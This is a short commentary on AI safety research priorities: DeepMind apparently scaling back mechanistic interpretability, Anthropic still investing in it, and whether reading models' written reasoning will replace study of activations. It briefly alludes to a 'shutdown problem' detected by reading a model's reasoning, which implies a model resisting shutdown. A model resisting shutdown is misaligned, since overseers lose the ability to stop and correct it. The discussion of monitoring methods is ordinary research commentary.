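Saphra and Wiegreffe suggested in 2024 that the AI alignment community, which had put much of its energy into mechanistic interpretability, might one day turn away from it. DeepMind's change of course looks at first like the start of that shift. The team says the work it now proposes is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that it doesn't mind what the work is called. A researcher who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities, commented that he had left interpretability out on purpose and that the outcome had been foreseeable.

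But the team gave up a goal and reduced its work on one tool. It still sees skill with model internals as its main advantage over other safety researchers, and it did not ask those who prefer full reverse engineering to stop. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was "doubling down", and in June 2026 it was still recruiting for its interpretability team, at higher pay than in January. So far the prediction has come true only for the hope of explaining a whole model, and only among some of the people who had that hope.

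The labs' priorities could still shift further without any announcement. If researchers always try the simplest method first, and reading a model's written reasoning keeps working as well as it did for the shutdown problem, safety teams will have fewer reasons to look at activations. University groups that study models for scientific reasons would then have more of the field to themselves, but fewer lab mentors for their students.
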